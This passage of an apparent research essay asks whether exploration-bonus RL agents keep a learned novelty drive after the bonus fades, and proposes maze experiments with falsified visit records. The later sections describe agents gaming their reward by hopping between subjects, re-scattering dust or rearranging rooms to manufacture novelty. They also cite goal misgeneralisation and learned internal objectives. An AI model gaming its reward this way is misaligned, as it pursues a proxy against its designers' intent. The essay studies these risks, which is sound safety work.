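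Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of snacks. They trained 107 students for either one or three days, after which the students learned that one of the two outcomes would now cost them money. Both groups pressed much less for that outcome, and longer training did not reliably change how much they adjusted. A statistical analysis still put 36 participants in a group that adjusted less, and they rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did. Across all participants, the correlation between how well the devaluation worked and how much behaviour changed was 0.32. Incomplete devaluation therefore explains only part of the variation, but enough to make it doubtful that an apparent habit is really a habit.

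### What carries over to a saturated bonus

Freezing a network's weights blocks new learning more completely than withholding food from a rat does. As *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* notes, an agent can keep choosing actions after its training ends without learning from them. A rat keeps learning during the test, including that the lever now produces nothing. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controls for this by measuring unrewarded pressing after two kinds of meal, one with the flavour that the mouse earned by pressing and one with a flavour it received only outside training. Since the lever is unrewarded both times, a difference in pressing suggests that the mouse is responding to the value of the earned flavour.

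But the usual interpretation of the rat test doesn't apply here, because an ordinary policy network with frozen weights cannot respond to a change in its reward. A fixed left turn and a general search for new corridors would therefore both count as habits in the psychologists' sense.

Changing the visit record is a better equivalent of spoiling the food. A record that falsely marks every corridor as visited removes the novelty itself, and the network can respond without learning anything new. SOFE's false-count test used this idea but left one cell unmarked.

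The human experiments also suggest checking the devaluation for each individual case. Some participants can still want the snack even when its average pleasantness has fallen. Similarly, a few corridors can still give a large enough bonus to justify a visit even when the average bonus is near zero.

Garrett et al. (2023) show that even a planner can appear insensitive to devaluation when it sorts its experiences into separate situations and plans within the one it believes it is in. An exploring agent that plans might likewise treat the test as a situation in which visits still earn reward. Persistence in a single test is therefore weak evidence about what causes it.

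### An experiment with a painted line

A better experiment would use mazes in which searching never helps the agent. Suppose a program generates 200 training mazes, each with eight empty side branches that are five squares deep. A painted line leads from the start to the exit, where the agent earns a reward of 1. The agent sees the squares next to it and receives a record of the squares it has visited in the current episode. It can do the task perfectly in any maze, including a new one, by following the line, so every step into a branch is exploration that the task doesn't require.

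One group of agents also receives the 1/n bonus on first entering each square in an episode, with a separate count for every square of every maze. The network can collect more of this bonus by using the visit record, but the bonus fades over training. A matched group has the same network, inputs, task reward and number of training steps, but no bonus. A third group receives bonuses of the same average size at random moments, which would show whether extra reward alone changes late behaviour. Each group needs at least ten independent runs, so that researchers can also measure how much agents with the same training differ.

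Training should continue until the bonus is flat. From the square next to the exit, a trip into a branch and back takes ten extra moves. At a discount factor of 0.99, the delay lowers the discounted return by about 0.096, while the five new squares add about 4.9 times the bonus. The trip stops being worthwhile when the bonus falls below about 0.02, after roughly 50 episodes that include a visit to that branch. After 1,000 such episodes, the bonus is 0.001.

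Researchers have to check the bonus on every square separately, because a branch's bonus stops shrinking when the agent abandons the branch. The agent may then collect no bonus while a bonus of 0.02 remains in the branch. Starting some episodes inside the branches would raise the visit counts there.

Researchers should also save a copy of each network while the bonus is still high, to check whether the agent ever learned to explore new mazes.

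Researchers freeze the agents' weights and run them in familiar and new mazes. They count how many branches each agent enters and check whether it prefers branches it has not yet visited. They use the matched agents to measure how many detours come from ordinary mistakes and random action choices.

**One test falsifies the visit record.** In some trials the record marks seven of the eight branches as visited, and the researchers pick the unmarked one at random. An agent that visits branches but ignores the record would enter the unmarked one first in about 12 of 100 trials, and only rarely in more than 20. In other trials the record marks all eight. The matched agents receive the same false records, because such unusual inputs could disturb any network.

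Researchers set the bonus to zero and resume training in half of the original mazes. The task reward stays at 1, so each detour still lowers the policy's return. During this training, researchers regularly test frozen copies of the policy in both halves of the mazes.

To judge whether the decline is slow, the researchers need to know how fast the same agents drop other detours. They could place coins in some branches of extra mazes during the original training, then remove the coins and time how long the agents keep visiting those branches. The two kinds of detour must reduce the agents' reward equally and start out equally probable, because a strong preference fades far more slowly than a weak one.

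The table shows what each account predicts.

| Test | Lag | Habit | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar maze, weights frozen | Detours to the branches that paid most recently | The same detours at the same junctions | Detours to whichever branches are still unvisited |
| New maze, weights frozen | Few detours, unless the branches resemble ones that recently paid | Fixed turns, such as always left, at junctions that look familiar | About as much exploration as in familiar mazes |
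| One branch marked unvisited | No preference for that branch | No preference for that branch | The agent goes to that branch |
| Every branch marked visited | Detours continue | Detours continue | The agent follows the line to the exit |
| Training resumed at zero bonus | Detours fall to the matched agents' level about as fast as coin detours | Detours outlast coin detours and remain in the mazes left out | Detours outlast coin detours, and any decline also appears in the mazes left out |

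The lag column assumes that the policy's outdated preferences are for particular places, but a general rule can also be outdated. An agent might go straight to the unmarked branch while frozen, then, once training resumes, stop seeking out branches anywhere as quickly as it stopped returning for coins. Such an agent would have had a temporary drive when it was frozen. The frozen tests show what kind of rule the weights contain, but finding out how long it lasts requires resuming training.

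The timing test depends on the task reward. If reaching the exit gave no reward, a lag, a habit or a drive could persist indefinitely in a policy-gradient learner, or an entropy term could remove any of them.

Researchers also need to watch what the agent does rather than rely on its critic. Langosco and colleagues let a CoinRun agent pass through the wall at the end of a level. The critic assigned its highest value to the position just in front of the wall, but the agent kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases. In the maze, the policy could likewise keep visiting the branches even if the critic assigned them no value.

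In the same study, Langosco and colleagues used a method that could help separate habits from drives. It tests whether an agent's path is better predicted by pursuit of a goal or by a fixed set of moves. In a small grid world, an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting position changed had about a 7% probability of being goal-directed, compared with over 99.9% for an agent that reliably went to the goal's old position. For the painted-line mazes, the list of possible goals would have to include "any unvisited branch", or the method could misclassify a drive as pursuit of a fixed destination. Langosco and colleagues warn that the method becomes impractical in large environments.

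None of these tests would show whether the network contains an explicit goal of finding new places. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system's behaviour appears to serve from an objective the system represents internally and uses to choose its actions. A network could head for unvisited branches through a simple learned response to the visit record, and that would still count as a learned drive.

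### Curiosity that can be satisfied

The difference between a reward and a drive matters for a possible argument about safety. A reward for learning progress disappears when there is nothing left to learn. One could therefore argue that it makes a safer kind of curiosity than a reward for prediction error, because the curiosity would end by itself and leave the agent free to do its task.

The argument is reasonable for a planner that follows its current bonus in a small, closed world, but an ordinary policy network adjusts less directly, and most environments are not closed.

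Suppose the model's error on a new subject starts at 1 and falls by a tenth of its current value with each update. The reward for progress is 0.1 on the first update and drops below 0.05 on the eighth, and a single subject can yield at most 1 in total. But if the agent switches to a new subject after every seventh update, it earns an average of about 0.075 per update for as long as new subjects keep appearing, even though the reward from each subject declines.

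An agent may also be able to create more of what it seeks. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that optimises the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but if it later finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so and keep sweeping. An agent with a drive for learnable novelty could similarly rearrange a room it already knows to have something new to learn. Forgetting could have a similar effect if the reward counts improvements but ignores setbacks. Each time the error of the agent's model rises from 0.5 to 1 and falls back to 0.5, the agent receives another 0.5 in reward, although the model has learned nothing overall.

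Even if the reward runs out, a drive conditioned on novelty may remain. An agent whose visit record covers its whole lifetime could stop exploring in its training mazes, then start again in an unfamiliar one. A safety test in familiar surroundings would not detect that drive.

A designer who wants the exploration to stop could keep training the policy after saturation on a steady supply of new mazes, with no bonus and with a task reward that arrives later if the agent takes useless detours. This would discourage the policy from entering corridors just because they are unvisited. It would probably also weaken the agent's ability to search when a later task requires it, unless some of the training mazes had no painted line, so that the agent had to search for the exit.
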